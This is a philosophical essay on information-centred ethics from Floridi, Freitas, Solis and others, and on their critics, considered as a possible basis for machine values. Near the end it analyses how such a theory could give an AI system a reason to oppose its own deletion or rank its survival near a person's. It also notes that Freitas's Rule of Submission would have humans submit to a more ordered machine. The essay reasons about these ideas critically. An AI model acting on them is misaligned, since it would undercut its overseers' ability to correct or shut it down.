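# Information-centred ethics as a foundation for machine values

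## What information-centred ethics claims and how to test it as a basis for machine values

Information-centred ethics is a family of moral theories that ground moral worth in information or organised structure, rather than in feeling, reason or life as older theories do. On these theories, a thing deserves some consideration simply because it has a structure, and destroying that structure is a basic kind of harm. The best-known version is the philosopher Luciano Floridi's information ethics (IE). In *Information ethics* (1999), Floridi argued that being, understood as information, is more fundamental than life, and that entropy, roughly the loss of information, is more fundamental than pain. His list of things with a moral claim includes people, animals, paintings, stones, stars, dead ancestors and generations not yet born. In his view, everything has such a claim, but it is small and other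 claims can override it.

Floridi wanted to give computer ethics a philosophical foundation rather than write goals for machines. Computer ethics studies problems such as hacking, software theft and privacy, and he complained that most philosophers rated it about as highly as the ethics of carpentry. In *Universal Ethics* (2019), the philosopher Clément Vidal and the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye look for a value that any agent could adopt, whether a human, an organisation, a robot, software or an extraterrestrial. They point out that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights would give no guidance to artificial agents in a virtual world, and that a purely human-centred ethics could not settle whether it would be wrong to destroy a newly found planet full of life.

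The idea is attractive to someone choosing a machine's goals for two reasons. First, the value does not depend on human beings, whose moral systems conflict and don't cover situations nobody has met before. Second, it may be measurable. Happiness is hard to define in a program, but programs already process bits and strings. Vidal and Delahaye stress that their value has a mathematical definition, so in principle it applies equally to a symphony, a rainforest or a simulated world. The recurring difficulty is whether one quantity can be independent of people, measurable and still worth pursuing.

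### Agents, patients and intrinsic value

Floridi treats every action as a relation between an agent, which acts, and a patient, which undergoes the effects. A moral agent is something whose actions can count as right or wrong. Floridi's conditions for responsibility are that the agent can come to know its situation and can plan, withhold or carry out its actions with some freedom and according to its own evaluations. A river and a dog both change the world without meeting those conditions. A moral patient is something that others can wrong and to which they owe consideration for its own sake. Something can have one role without the other, as a newborn baby is a moral patient long before it is a moral agent.

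Floridi sorts ethical theories by whether they focus on the agent, the action or the patient, meaning whatever is acted on. Virtue ethics focuses on the agent's character, while theories of duty, consequences and social contract focus on the action. Medical and environmental ethics start from the patient. IE does too, but it counts lifeless things as patients as well as living ones. A machine could be either an agent or a patient. Its values concern its role as an agent, specifically which patients it should take into account and how much.

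Intrinsic value is the worth a thing has in itself, apart from its use to anyone. In *Complex-Information Ethics Theory*, the physician Ken Solis (2022) credits a tallgrass prairie with intrinsic value but gives a Christian cross only instrumental value, since a stranger who did not know what it stood for could forgivably burn the wood to keep warm. In a machine, intrinsic values would be the most basic goals, and the machine would keep or discard everything else according to its usefulness for those goals.

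### Two kinds of entropy

Thermodynamic entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's parts fit its overall condition. The formula is S = k log W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is a constant. Total entropy never falls, according to the second law of thermodynamics, which is why an ice cube in a glass of water melts into a state of higher entropy and does not form again by itself.

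Shannon entropy belongs to the theory of communication that the engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948. It is the average number of bits needed to specify an outcome drawn from a known distribution:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, and H is the average surprise. Each face of a fair coin has probability ½ and a surprise of 1 bit, so H is 1 bit per toss. A two-headed coin lands heads with probability 1, which has a surprise of 0, so H is 0. The surprise of a single outcome can be much larger than the entropy. Solis imagines a burglar alarm that sounds for one minute in ten years. That minute has a surprise of about 22.3 bits, but the average over the ten years is less than five millionths of a bit per minute.

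The formula does not measure meaning. As Floridi notes, a string of nonsense symbols and a meaningful sentence may have the same information content in this sense. The formula also assigns the highest values to randomness, which is a problem for anyone who wants information to stand for order. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described information as the negative of entropy, which is defensible as a way of speaking because a message lowers its receiver's uncertainty and one can call the drop negative. Solis goes further and concludes from a minus sign in his version of Shannon's formula that information is mathematically the opposite of thermodynamic entropy. The minus sign is a mistake, because for M equally likely messages Shannon's formula gives H = log₂ M, a positive number with the same form as S = k log W. The mathematics therefore does not show that information is good and entropy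 bad, and a machine that maximised Shannon entropy could do very well by producing random noise.

Floridi uses "entropy" to mean the destruction or impoverishment of information objects, which he calls metaphysical entropy. Bynum's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computer and Information Ethics* state that neither Floridi's "entropy" nor his "information" is the quantity that physicists use, so IE cannot use physicists' measurements of them.

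### From Wiener to Solis

The moral reading of entropy goes back to Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) suggested that we could call the random element in the universe evil without stretching language too far. He meant evil in St Augustine's sense, as a lack or incompleteness without malice. In the chapter *Progress and Entropy*, he calls disorganisation the scientist's "arch enemy" and describes living things and machines as pockets where entropy falls for a time.

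Steve Heims, in his introduction to a later edition, quotes Wiener as saying that "our main obligation is to establish arbitrary enclaves of order and system". The word "arbitrary" matters because Wiener learned from physics that order is rare and does not last, but not which order to build. For that he turned to human beings. According to the philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Wiener held that the purpose of a human life is to flourish by learning, reasoning and adapting, and that a just society protects each person's freedom to develop, treats people equally and shows good will without limit. Later writers drew on Wiener's vocabulary, but he did not himself give rights to inanimate objects such as stones.

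Bynum built on this with what he calls Flourishing Ethics. According to Kantar, one part of it deals with human beings and a more general part deals with every physical entity in the universe. Bynum (2018), in *Ethics, Information, and Our "It-from-Bit" Universe*, explains the physical picture with a house. A builder starts with piles of lumber, bricks and pipes, and they become a house when he puts them into the right relations in space and time. If enough of those relations are erased, the house is damaged or gone. This is a fair account of what makes something a house, but it does not yet show that losing the structure is bad, because a torture chamber loses its structure in the same way when somebody knocks it down. Kantar and Bynum (2021), in *Global ethics for the digital age*, extended Flourishing Ethics to the activities and decisions of robots, cyborgs and artificially intelligent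 agents.

Robert Freitas proposed a bolder principle in *Xenology* (1979), a long manuscript on extraterrestrial life that he wrote between 1975 and 1979 and at first circulated privately. He wanted rules for first contact between civilisations of very unequal intelligence. He thought Kant's ethics useless for this purpose because Kant recognised only rational and non-rational beings and left no room for minds of a higher order than ours. His replacement, thermoethics, values order in the universe as a whole and holds that living beings should act to minimise the universe's total entropy. Vidal and Delahaye trace the general approach to Wilhelm Ostwald's *Der energetische Imperativ* of 1912.

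Freitas derived three duties, in order of priority: do not destroy, preserve, and create. He also held that the more "negentropic" a being is, meaning the more order it embodies and produces, the greater its rights and responsibilities. The physics is shaky because total entropy cannot fall. The most anyone can do is slow its rise, and as Solis observes, eating and digesting a meal raises it. If Freitas's principle is taken literally, every meal does some harm. He clearly meant that life should build as much complexity as it can from the available matter and energy, but that is a different goal from slowing entropy and needs its own measure.

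Floridi presented IE at a conference in Rotterdam in March 1998. He values the existence and flourishing of every information object, together with the whole environment they make up, which he calls the infosphere. Vidal and Delahaye value organised complexity, which they measure by logical depth, roughly the time an object's shortest program takes to produce it. Solis values complex systems such as organisms, ecosystems and societies for themselves, and meaningful or rare artefacts for what they do for agents.

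Because of these differences, machines built on the three theories would protect different things. For Vidal and Delahaye, a Beethoven symphony has intrinsic worth because of its rich structure, but for Solis it has none because it does not organise itself or adapt. A pebble has a moral claim under Floridi's theory but not under Solis's.

### Four tests for a foundation

A moral theory written for people can leave gaps, because its readers will fill them and stop before doing anything absurd. A machine that follows its goal literally does neither. Wiener saw this danger early and illustrated it with fairy tales, warning that a djinnee found in a bottle had better stay there. The four tests below set out what a theory would need if nobody could count on the good sense of the agent applying it.

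**Reasons.** Is there a reason to accept the value, beyond its being tidy and general? A machine with the goal of preserving structure will preserve it whether or not structure is worth preserving, so its designers need the reason before they build it. Solis argues that without complex systems there would be no moral agents, and so no ethics. But the same is true of the sun and of atoms, which he excludes from moral concern, arguing that people cannot significantly affect them. Being a precondition of ethics therefore does not seem to be enough, and it looks more like usefulness than intrinsic value. Vidal and Delahaye rely more on their theory's agreement with what most people already believe, such as that murder is wrong and that endangered species and works of art deserve protection. This agreement is some evidence for the theory, but it makes human judgement the authority, and it cannot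 support the theory in the unfamiliar cases for which they wanted a universal value.

One test of information-centred ethics is whether it yields definite answers. An agent has to act, and where its values don't settle what to do, its choice will depend on accidents of its programming. Floridi concedes that his information ethics will not be immediately useful for particular problems, and offers it as the ground for principles that might be. Vidal and Delahaye also admit that their value "does not lead in practice to simple solutions". In one of their examples, large tables of prime numbers were worth keeping in the nineteenth century but are now worth deleting, because computers can regenerate them so quickly. That answer is clear, but it depends on knowing what machines can do and what people will want to look up. Freitas comes closest to a decision procedure because he ranks duties strictly.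 But he also allows an agent to reduce order locally if the universe gains on balance, which replaces the ranking with a calculation nobody knows how to do.

**Measurement.** One test is whether anyone can measure the value without relying on human judgement. A machine pursues the number in its program, so any gap between that number and the real value will show up in its behaviour. Solis's illustration of entropy shows how judgement enters. A teenager's bedroom has far more messy arrangements than tidy ones, so mess has the higher entropy. But somebody must decide which arrangements are tidy before the counting can start, because any one exact messy arrangement is just as rare as any one exact tidy arrangement. Physicists group arrangements by quantities such as temperature and pressure, whereas the grouping in the bedroom example depends on what people want from bedrooms. Shannon entropy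 has a similar problem, since somebody must supply the probabilities.

Logical depth needs neither, but no program can compute it in general, and someone still has to decide how to encode a forest as a string of bits. Solis thinks every existing measure of complexity is flawed and instead uses a checklist of features that specialists broadly accept. Bob Doyle, who writes as the Information Philosopher, holds that we can in principle calculate the good in a thing as the negative entropy it contains, but admits that no single value can decide between two goods. The legal scholar Michael Bohlander makes a related complaint that only humans have so far taken part in discussions of law for all intelligent beings, including proposals based on thermodynamics. This does not refute the theories, since people also discovered arithmetic, but anyone who claims that a measure is independent of the people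 who devised it has to show that it is.

One test is whether the verdicts stay acceptable when an agent pursues the value hard. People usually hold a principle alongside many others and drop it when it leads to bad results, while a machine with one goal has no other principle to weigh against it. Under Freitas's Rule of Submission, which extends his own principle, every race should willingly submit to the ordering acts of a more negentropic race, provided the information gained exceeds the entropy suffered. He was thinking of aliens, but if a machine embodied and produced more order than humanity does, the rule would oblige people to submit to it whenever that condition was met.

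*Good*, a conference paper from Xi'an Jiaotong University, argues against Floridi that shutting out entropy entirely would end change in nature, make thought and science rigid, and lead society to autocracy. This objection is strong against a goal of simply preventing disorder, but weaker against Floridi's theory as he states it, or Vidal and Delahaye's, because under both, structure should grow as well as last. A single-minded agent following either theory could, however, overdo the growth.

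## The argument that every information object has moral worth

Before anyone builds a machine to protect every information object, they need a reason to think that information objects deserve protection. The fullest one comes from Floridi, in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* (2002), which builds on his 1999 paper. Together the two papers contain the following argument:

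1. Moral concern has widened over the centuries, from citizens to all human beings and then to animals and ecosystems.
2. People who stopped the widening earlier chose a feature such as reason, feeling or life as the limit, and each choice was a bias.
3. At a high enough level of abstraction, every entity is an information object.
4. Stopping there leaves nothing out, so it involves no bias.
5. Every entity therefore has a minimal moral worth as an information object, which weightier considerations can override.

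Floridi's 1999 paper describes how moral theory, once concerned with the Athenian gentleman, slowly came to include women, people of other cultures and members of every social class, all as free and rational agents. Medical and environmental ethics then added newborn babies and others who cannot reason, along with other forms of life. Land ethics, which also counts soils and waters, comes closest to IE, but he finds that it too has a bias, against technology and artefacts.

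### Levels of abstraction

A level of abstraction is the set of features used to describe a thing for a given purpose. Floridi gives the example of a woman called Mary, who can be described as a particular individual or, more and more broadly, as a woman, a human, an animal, a living thing and a physical body. Each broader description uses fewer features and fits more things, and Floridi calls it a higher level. At the informational level, Mary is data about her state and attributes, together with the operations that determine how she responds to what happens to her, though Floridi does not claim that she is nothing more than this. The same kind of description fits a customer profile in a company's database.

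The form of description comes from object-oriented programming, a way of writing software in which each object combines data with the operations it can perform. A chess pawn's data, for example, are its colour and its position on the board, and its operations are the rules for moving, capturing and promotion. A player who has lost the wooden piece can replace it with a cork and continue the same game.

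The pawn example shows that an informational description can capture everything that matters for some purpose, but not that what it captures has worth. A level of description covers more things by leaving out details, and those details may be what gives Mary her worth. For example, we can describe Mary and a rock at a level where mass is the only feature and they differ only in how much they have, but nobody concludes that having mass makes a thing worthy of respect. The step from "everything is an information object" to "everything has some worth" therefore needs a further reason to think that information, unlike mass, is good. Floridi looks for that reason in a revision of Kant.

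### The revision of Kant

Kant divided things into those with a price, which we can replace with an equivalent, and those with dignity, which have no equivalent. He gave dignity only to free and rational beings, because only a good will can be the source of moral goodness. The beings who can show respect are therefore the same ones who deserve it. Floridi objects to Kant's inference that a thing without absolute worth has only relative worth, meaning that it is useful or appealing to somebody. A thing could instead have a limited worth of its own, which matters morally without being absolute. That seems right, since an animal's freedom from pain matters to some degree even if nobody has a use for the animal or is fond of it.

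To press the point, Floridi supposes that Mary has been brain-dead from birth and will never be capable of free action. Most people think that she still deserves some respect, and that doctors may not simply help themselves to her organs. He gives the Kantian four ways to respond:

- Mary has no claim to respect. This is consistent, but it clashes with what most people believe about her.
- It is logically possible for Mary to be free. That is equally true of a chicken.
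- Mary has the potential for freedom. The example rules this out, because her condition is irreversible.
- Mary would have been free in normal circumstances. This shows that she would have deserved respect, and not that she does.

His own answer is to distinguish local attributes from inherited ones. In object-oriented programming, a class of objects inherits features from the more general class above it and may add its own. Freedom is local to persons, while Mary inherits other attributes from more general kinds of thing, such as living organisms. If she lacks freedom, we can still respect her for what she inherits. If she is no longer alive, she is still an information object, and he thinks this too deserves a little respect. He calls the theory minimalist because it is meant to identify the least a thing must have to deserve any respect.

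The revision allows for patients other than rational agents but does not settle how many there are. Someone can accept it and still hold that feeling gives an animal its worth, that life gives a tree its worth, and that a pebble has none. Floridi's intermediate suggestion, that we could respect Mary as an organism capable of feelings, is also awkward because a person who has been brain-dead from birth has no feelings. This slip helps his case, though, because it means that neither reason nor feeling explains the respect people have for her. His critics press him on what does explain it.

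### Whether the widening supports its endpoint

In *There's something about Mary* (2004), the philosopher Kenneth Himma went through Floridi's arguments one by one. He makes two objections to the appeal to the history of widening moral concern. First, the later stages are disputed. By his account, moral standing for animals was still a minority view among philosophers and the public, and moral standing for ecosystems was a fringe one. Second, even if every stage so far was correct, the fact that theorists have widened the circle is no reason to widen it again.

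The earlier extensions of moral concern make the problem worse, because the arguments for them started from something people already cared about, not from a trend. Opponents of slavery pointed out that slaves reason, suffer and love their children just as slave owners do. Peter Singer argued for animals from the fact that they suffer, and Aldo Leopold argued for ecosystems from the fact that their members depend on one another, as the members of a human community do. Himma makes this observation about the arguments for animals, plants and ecosystems, and so he thinks "biased" is the wrong word for them. Any persuasive argument has to begin with what its audience already believes. It is hard to find a similar starting point for information objects, since hardly anyone cares about a friend because the friend is an information object.

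Himma looked for such a starting point, and the best he found was curiosity. People want to know whether a theorem is true even when the answer has no practical use, so they seem to value information for its own sake. But "intrinsic value" can mean either that people value something for its own sake or that they owe it moral duties. People value happiness for its own sake, yet nobody thinks we owe duties to happiness. If information is valuable in the same way, it is good for people to have it, but an information object such as a rock still has no moral claim on anyone.

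The charge of bias has a second weakness, which Floridi himself exposed. In 2002 he asked why life should count and existence should not, and said that drawing the line at life reflects an arbitrary choice of level. In 2008, answering the critic Bernd Carsten Stahl, he wrote that a level is right only for a purpose, just as a tool is right only for a job. He added that levels rarely form a hierarchy, and he denied that the infosphere is the highest one. Both remarks are sensible, but they damage his earlier argument, which called the informational level the highest. If the right level depends on the purpose, then someone who wants to know whom she might hurt has an excellent reason to look for feeling, and is not biased in doing so. And if levels do not form a single hierarchy, there is no final level at which the widening of moral concern must end.

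### Mary, rocks and descriptions

Himma also doubts that Mary's case needs IE. Many people who give moral standing only to persons hold that respect for a person extends to the body she leaves behind, and some would include anyone who was on the way to becoming a person. Religious believers may say that Mary has a soul or that God made her. One could even say that physical existence gives a thing some standing. Himma is not drawn to that idea, but he finds it more plausible than the claim that a thing has standing because it fits a certain description.

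Himma's stronger objection is that IE doesn't explain the respect it should explain. People treat a stillborn child with more reverence than a miscarried foetus, and both with more reverence than a rock, yet all three have the same status as information objects. Floridi can answer that other features, such as life or reason, add to a thing's worth at other levels of abstraction. Himma anticipated this answer and replied that anyone who rejects IE can use those features too. He seems to be right, because wherever another feature makes a difference, that feature explains the difference, and the informational level contributes nothing that we could detect.

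A reader can also give up the belief about Mary. Himma reports that students who think death ends a person completely will often, on reflection, drop the idea that we owe anything to the dead. He keeps that belief, but he is more confident that he owes nothing to a nuclear weapon or a heap of garbage. If he had to accept duties both to the dead and to such objects, or to neither, he would accept neither. Floridi's argument therefore works only on readers who are more confident in the belief about Mary than they are that we owe nothing to garbage.

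Himma's last objection rests on reading Floridi's "information object" as a set of propositions that describe a thing. Mary has a body and a location, but the set of propositions about her is abstract, like the number two, and nobody can destroy it. This causes a problem for Floridi's thought experiment about two worlds that are identical except that somebody has destroyed a unique database in one of them. Floridi judges the world that still has the database to be very slightly better, only because it contains more. On Himma's reading, both worlds contain the same information objects, because the description of the database survives its destruction. His reading also counts too many things as information objects. A childless woman might have had a son, and a consistent description of that son exists, so the son who never lived would have a claim to respect. This is close to what Floridi accepted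 in 1999, when he wrote that information ethics treats every logically possible entity as an information entity.

In his answer to Stahl, Floridi says this reading misunderstands informational entities by taking them as descriptions of something else. He explains the metaphysics behind this reply more clearly in a later set of answers to critics, *The Philosophy of Information as a Conceptual Framework* (Floridi, 2010). There he argues that both physical and mathematical objects are patterns of relations, with "structures all the way down". On that theory, Mary's structure is what she is, not a description of her, and somebody who burns the only copy of a database destroys a real pattern.

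This answers the complaint that nobody can destroy an information object, but only if we accept a theory about the ultimate nature of everything. It also creates a new difficulty, because Floridi says that non-Euclidean triangles exist, since we can interact with them at some level of abstraction, and that the features of such structures do not depend on what anyone wants. If so, some things exist that nobody can damage. In 2002, however, Floridi had based the worth of all existing things partly on the claim that every one of them can be enhanced or damaged. He could restrict moral worth to things that an action can make worse. That would be reasonable, but moral worth would then depend on being open to damage rather than on being information.

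### Brey's alternative: value to persons

*Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, by the philosopher Philip Brey (2008), is a more sympathetic critique. Brey agrees with Floridi that human beings are not the only moral patients and that some lifeless things deserve respect, but he disagrees about the reason. He argues that we respect other people's property for the sake of its owners, and that a gift from a lover matters because of what it means to the person who received it. A rock formation may matter as a product of nature or for what it offers future generations, and a painting may matter as a symbol of a nation. These things don't need any worth of their own to matter in these ways. Brey also asks why one minimal feature that all things share should explain every case, when organisms, rocks and paintings might each matter for a different reason.

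Floridi replied in 2008 that Brey had reversed his reasoning. He holds that things deserve respect because they have intrinsic value, and he does not infer the value from the respect. Similarly, a flat battery explains why a car won't start, but a car that won't start may just be out of petrol. This is logically fair. But in 2002 Floridi had cited a code that tells geologists not to paint bright numbers on rock faces, and UNESCO's protection of oral traditions, as signs that people already respect lifeless things for themselves. If respect does not show intrinsic value, those examples don't show that lifeless things have it.

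Floridi's remaining argument is about the burden of proof. He proposes that, since nobody has shown that anything in the universe lacks worth, we treat everything as worthy until "proven guilty". Brey had asked for good reasons before people start valuing things in a new way. Floridi answers that history is full of people who saw no worth in slaves, women, Jews or foreigners, and that their view was wrong even before anyone refuted it. He adds that it makes sense to demand reasons before we start hating something but not before we start loving it, so "we should not fear to respect the universe too much".

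The historical point is a good reply to anybody who treats common opinion as proof. The point about love is weaker, because an agent with limited time and materials has less for other moral patients when it uses some on one. Wrongly counting something as a patient can therefore hurt the existing ones. Floridi reduces this problem by letting weightier claims override lighter ones, but the more easily the new claims are overridden, the less difference it makes to admit them.

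Brey's other main objection is that, considered purely as information objects, a human being and a vat of toxic waste deserve equal protection. Floridi replies that all things can have some worth without having equal worth, just as all physical things are extended in space without being the same size. This answers the charge that IE makes all things equal, although he invited it in 1999 by referring to an "equal right to exist". But a difference in size is itself a difference in extension, so we need no second theory to say that a whale is bigger than a mouse. The analogy therefore does not answer Brey's complaint that the difference between a person and toxic waste comes from reason or feeling, which lie outside the informational level.

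Brey and Floridi also disagree about whether information exists apart from observers. Brey argues that a thing's intrinsic worth must come from properties that don't depend on who is looking. We can learn a tree's age from its rings only because we have the concepts of a tree, a ring and a year, and a Martian with other concepts might learn something different from the same trunk. Floridi replies that water does not become H₂O merely because somebody chooses to describe it chemically. This answers the worry about choosing a level of description, but it doesn't show that the informational description is as well founded as the chemical one. Floridi offers the informational description as metaphysics rather than science, so Brey can still ask for a better argument.

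Brey suggests that Floridi keep the duties but change their foundation, so that we would respect lifeless things because of their actual or potential value to particular people or animals, or to humanity as a whole. Floridi thinks this would set ethics back several decades, to a human-centred and strongly Western outlook. That description may be accurate, but it doesn't refute the proposal. The main drawback of Brey's proposal is that a canyon on a planet no creature will ever see would have no claim to survive, which many people can accept. A machine that followed Brey would protect a unique archive and have little reason to care about a piece of lint. But it would first have to find out what people and animals value, and IE was attractive because it seemed to make this unnecessary.

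### The demand for suffering or preferences

Doyle argued in a 2010 critique of IE that a thing cannot be a victim if it cannot suffer and has no preferences. This is the most familiar objection to counting lifeless things as moral patients, and Singer had already said much the same about stones. A schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does nothing against its interests, because it has none, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being kicked.

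In 2002, Floridi had discussed a milder version of this demand, made by the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor. Taylor held that every organism, whether or not it can feel, has a good of its own, meaning that we can benefit or harm it without reference to anybody else, so he counted trees as well as mice. Floridi thinks that this test gives odd results. Companies, political parties and software agents pass because they pursue goals, but God, if God exists, fails because nobody can benefit or harm God. The two giant Buddhas near Bamiyan also fail. Floridi therefore replaces "benefit or harm" with "enhance or damage", and a thing's flourishing with its mere existence. With those changes, a spider, a statue and a database all qualify.

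This comes closest in these papers to answering Doyle, but it fails. The change of wording widens the class of patients but loses the reason for caring about them. Starving a dog makes things go worse for the dog, whereas blunting a knife makes nothing go worse for the knife. It only makes it a worse knife, by a standard that belongs to the people who want to cut things. Himma complains more generally that Floridi asserts that harm is just one kind of damage, but never argues that the difference between them is morally unimportant. Himma also thinks that the good of a company is really the good of its shareholders, which would remove one of the odd results.

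The other oddities are problems for Taylor but not for Doyle. A program can pursue a goal without suffering or preferring anything, so a test of suffering or preferences need not count it as having moral worth. Mary is the harder case for Doyle because she can neither suffer nor prefer anything. Brey's account helps here, because Mary's family cares what happens to her body, as do other people who want the helpless to be treated decently. Together, the two views can explain most of the respect people show her without giving worth to information as such. They do not cover a Mary whom nobody has ever cared about. People who think even she deserves respect have some reason to look for another basis for moral worth, though they could attribute it to human life without extending it to every information object.

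### Solis's argument from the preconditions of ethics

Solis uses a different argument to reach a narrower conclusion. He argues that complex systems have intrinsic value because ethics could not exist without them. This argument depends on an unstated premise, that whatever ethics needs in order to exist is valuable in itself.

That premise is false as a general rule. A precondition of something good can be useful, neutral or bad. Forgiveness requires wrongdoing and courage requires danger, but this does not make wrongdoing or danger valuable. Appealing to the value of moral agents themselves does not rescue the argument. It gives us a good reason to look after the systems that sustain them, but it gives an ecosystem only instrumental value, and gives no value to an ecosystem on which no agent depends.

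His exemption for the sun and atoms, on the grounds that people cannot affect them, weakens his argument further. Being out of reach would explain why nobody has duties towards the sun, but it has no bearing on whether the sun has value. To be consistent, he would have to say that the sun has intrinsic value and that we happen to have no occasion to respect it. The exemption also depends on how powerful the agent is. If a civilisation or a machine learned to dismantle stars, the sun would no longer be exempt, even though the sun itself had not changed.

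### AI systems as moral patients

Under IE, an AI system is a moral patient, and so are a spreadsheet and a thermostat. In *Understanding Information Ethics*, Floridi (2009) proposes reinterpreting every patient in informational terms, including humans, animals and engineered entities. He says that people often misread him as adding digital things to an existing list of patients. Under his proposal, an AI system needs no inner life to have a claim, and its claim starts from the same minimum as that of the file that stores it.

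Accounts of AI welfare from 2025 and 2026 commonly require more for moral worth than being an information object. Some writers require sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Others would accept agency, roughly the ability to have goals of one's own and act on them flexibly. Suppose that a company holds a thousand copies of a model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, and deletes them one after another. Floridi calls it silly to treat the destruction of an old copy of a database as a moral crime, but he thinks that destroying a unique database can matter a little. By the same reasoning, the first 999 deletions would hardly count and the last would be a small loss. Somebody who cares about sentience would ask whether the model suffers when it runs. If it did, starting a thousand copies could be terrible and deleting them all could be kind. The model's informational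 structure would not reveal this, because it could be equally rich with or without suffering.

Agency accounts are closer to Taylor's view. Floridi noticed that a test based on pursuing goals can admit software agents. Such a test can also distinguish a system that plans and acts from the same system's weights on a disk, whereas under IE both qualify for the same reason. Himma allows that an extraordinarily sophisticated computer might be conscious and therefore be a moral agent, but adds that this would have nothing to do with its corresponding to an information object, since rocks correspond to information objects too.

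IE has one practical advantage, which is that people can apply it without first solving the problem of consciousness, but the advantage is small. Floridi says that the informational level can still guide an agent when every other level is irrelevant. This seldom happens with AI systems, because users, owners and the cost of electricity are usually relevant. If a system showed signs of distress, its developers would need to know whether the distress was real, and IE does not address that question.

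Floridi's principle of ontic solidarity tells an agent to treat everything in the infosphere, itself included, as having at least a minimal worth that other considerations can override. An AI system that accepted this principle would have a small moral reason to oppose its own deletion. Human safety would normally outweigh that reason. But Floridi also assigns the highest worth to moral agents, because they can protect and enrich the infosphere, and he maintains that software can be a moral agent. A system that accepted both claims could conclude that its own survival mattered about as much as a person's, even if no one had shown that it feels or wants anything.

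## Three cases offered as evidence: vandalism, unfeeling cows and a dead body

Floridi's 1999 paper also gives an argument for IE that does not depend on the history of moral concern. Floridi describes situations that he expects most people to find wrong, and argues that IE explains their reaction better than other theories do. Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. A detective makes one when she concludes that the gardener broke in because nobody else's boots fit the prints. The strength of such an inference depends on whether its starting facts are right and whether rival explanations have been considered fairly.

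### The boy in the dump

A boy is playing in a dump full of old cars. Nobody else goes there, and nobody uses the cars or will ever want to. He throws stones at their windscreens and lights and enjoys himself enormously. Floridi thinks most of us would mildly disapprove and call this vandalism.

According to Floridi, consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, find it hard to say why the game isn't good, since it makes the boy happy and hurts nobody. They could suggest a better use of his time, but that would not make the game wrong. Kantians can't complain that he is using another person merely as a means, because he is alone. If they ask whether everyone could act as he does, he can invite everyone to join in. Floridi thinks virtue ethics comes closest, because it can warn that the game may spoil the boy's character. But he finds this circular, since we expect the game to spoil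 the boy only because we already disapprove of it. He also suggests that the game could be useful practice, as similar play may have been for David before he killed Goliath.

According to IE, the boy does not respect the cars for what they are and "pointlessly" increases the entropy in the dump. Floridi adds that we blame the boy's "lack of care". But whether the damage is pointless depends on what the boy is trying to do, and lack of care is a fault in the boy. A defender of virtue ethics can make both criticisms without mentioning entropy. She can also criticise the pleasure he now takes in wrecking things, without predicting how he will turn out. Kant similarly held in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that wanton destruction of beautiful things in nature goes against a person's duty to himself. Volkman's *Why information ethics must begin with virtue ethics* defends a virtue-based alternative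 to IE that starts from particular situations instead of one impartial foundation.

Floridi could ask why it is a fault to enjoy destroying worthless things, unless they have some worth. One answer is that most things within a boy's reach belong to somebody, so a taste for smashing them usually leads to harm. If he smashed only abandoned cars and was careful with everything else, many people might find little to criticise. Businesses called rage rooms charge customers to smash old crockery and televisions, and few people call the customers vandals.

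When Floridi retold the story in *The Ethics of Information* (2013), he asked readers to suppose "for the sake of argument" that the boy's behaviour is wrong. This is more cautious, but it weakens the case as evidence. If the wrongness is only assumed, the story shows how IE would explain it but gives no reason to prefer IE to a theory on which the boy does nothing wrong.

### The cows that feel nothing

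In Floridi's second case, scientists engineer and clone cows that cannot feel anything. People carve meat from the cows' living bodies whenever they want some, without killing them. Floridi sets aside whether anyone should create such animals and asks why we find this treatment repugnant.

He says the carving has no bad effects, so consequentialists have no objection, and that Kant's principles do not apply to cows. A virtue ethicist can ask what kind of people we would become, but he thinks this is not the whole explanation. According to IE, the cow is still a body whose "integrity and unity demand respect". He even says we should try to restore its ability to feel, because it was originally a sentient being. That doesn't fit his example, in which the cows never had feelings.

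His explanation would also apply to lettuces. A lettuce is a living body with its own integrity and, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing, yet people cut lettuces without repugnance. A more likely explanation is that carving a living cow looks like cruelty. The cow has eyes and a face, and a reader told that it feels nothing may still picture an animal in pain. If so, people would mind much less about cutting the same amount of muscle from a slab grown in a tank.

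Floridi sees nothing wrong with cloning your own lungs for later use, because they will serve their purpose, but he finds it repugnant to keep an unfeeling cloned twin as a source of organs. He says that taking the twin's arm would turn the twin into something "it was not meant to be". But whoever made the twin meant it to supply organs, just as they meant the lungs to be transplanted. To say that the twin had some other purpose, Floridi has to appeal to what human bodies are normally for, and the twin's informational structure does not determine that.

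The 2013 version concedes that unfeeling cows might be better on the whole if they did less environmental damage. A consequentialist would agree and add that unfeeling cows could spare ordinary cows a great deal of suffering. Perhaps people should therefore overrule their repugnance, and a theory gains little support from explaining a mistaken feeling.

### Hector's body

Floridi takes his third case from the *Iliad*. Achilles has killed Hector in revenge for the death of his friend Patroclus. For days he drags the body behind his chariot around Patroclus's tomb, and he refuses to return it to Hector's family.

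Here Floridi admits that two of the rival theories give grounds for condemning what happens. Consequentialists can point to the pain of Hector's father Priam, his wife Andromache and the other Trojans. Virtue ethicists can condemn Achilles for his contempt for the dead, the family, the gods and the customs of war. Floridi finds Kantian ethics less useful, because Achilles is willing for others to act as he does. A Kantian would reply that the test is what people can rationally will, so an angry man's willingness does not settle the matter. Floridi claims that only IE applies to the dead person himself. He relies on a speech in which the god Apollo complains that Achilles is outraging "senseless clay", which Floridi reads as defending the view that even a lifeless object deserves respect.

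The poem gives him less support than he suggests. In Homer, Apollo covers the body with a golden shield so that the dragging does not tear it. The outrage happens without the damage that IE's argument depends on. In his speech, Apollo also mentions Hector's sacrifices to the gods, the relatives who want to see him and give him a funeral, and Achilles' loss of pity and shame. In their notes for Dickinson College Commentaries, Thomas Van Nortwick and Geoffrey Steadman say the charge against Achilles is a lack of compassion. They compare it with Ajax's rebuke of Achilles in Book 9 for ignoring his living comrades. They also note that one editor, West, brackets the line about senseless clay as a possible later addition.

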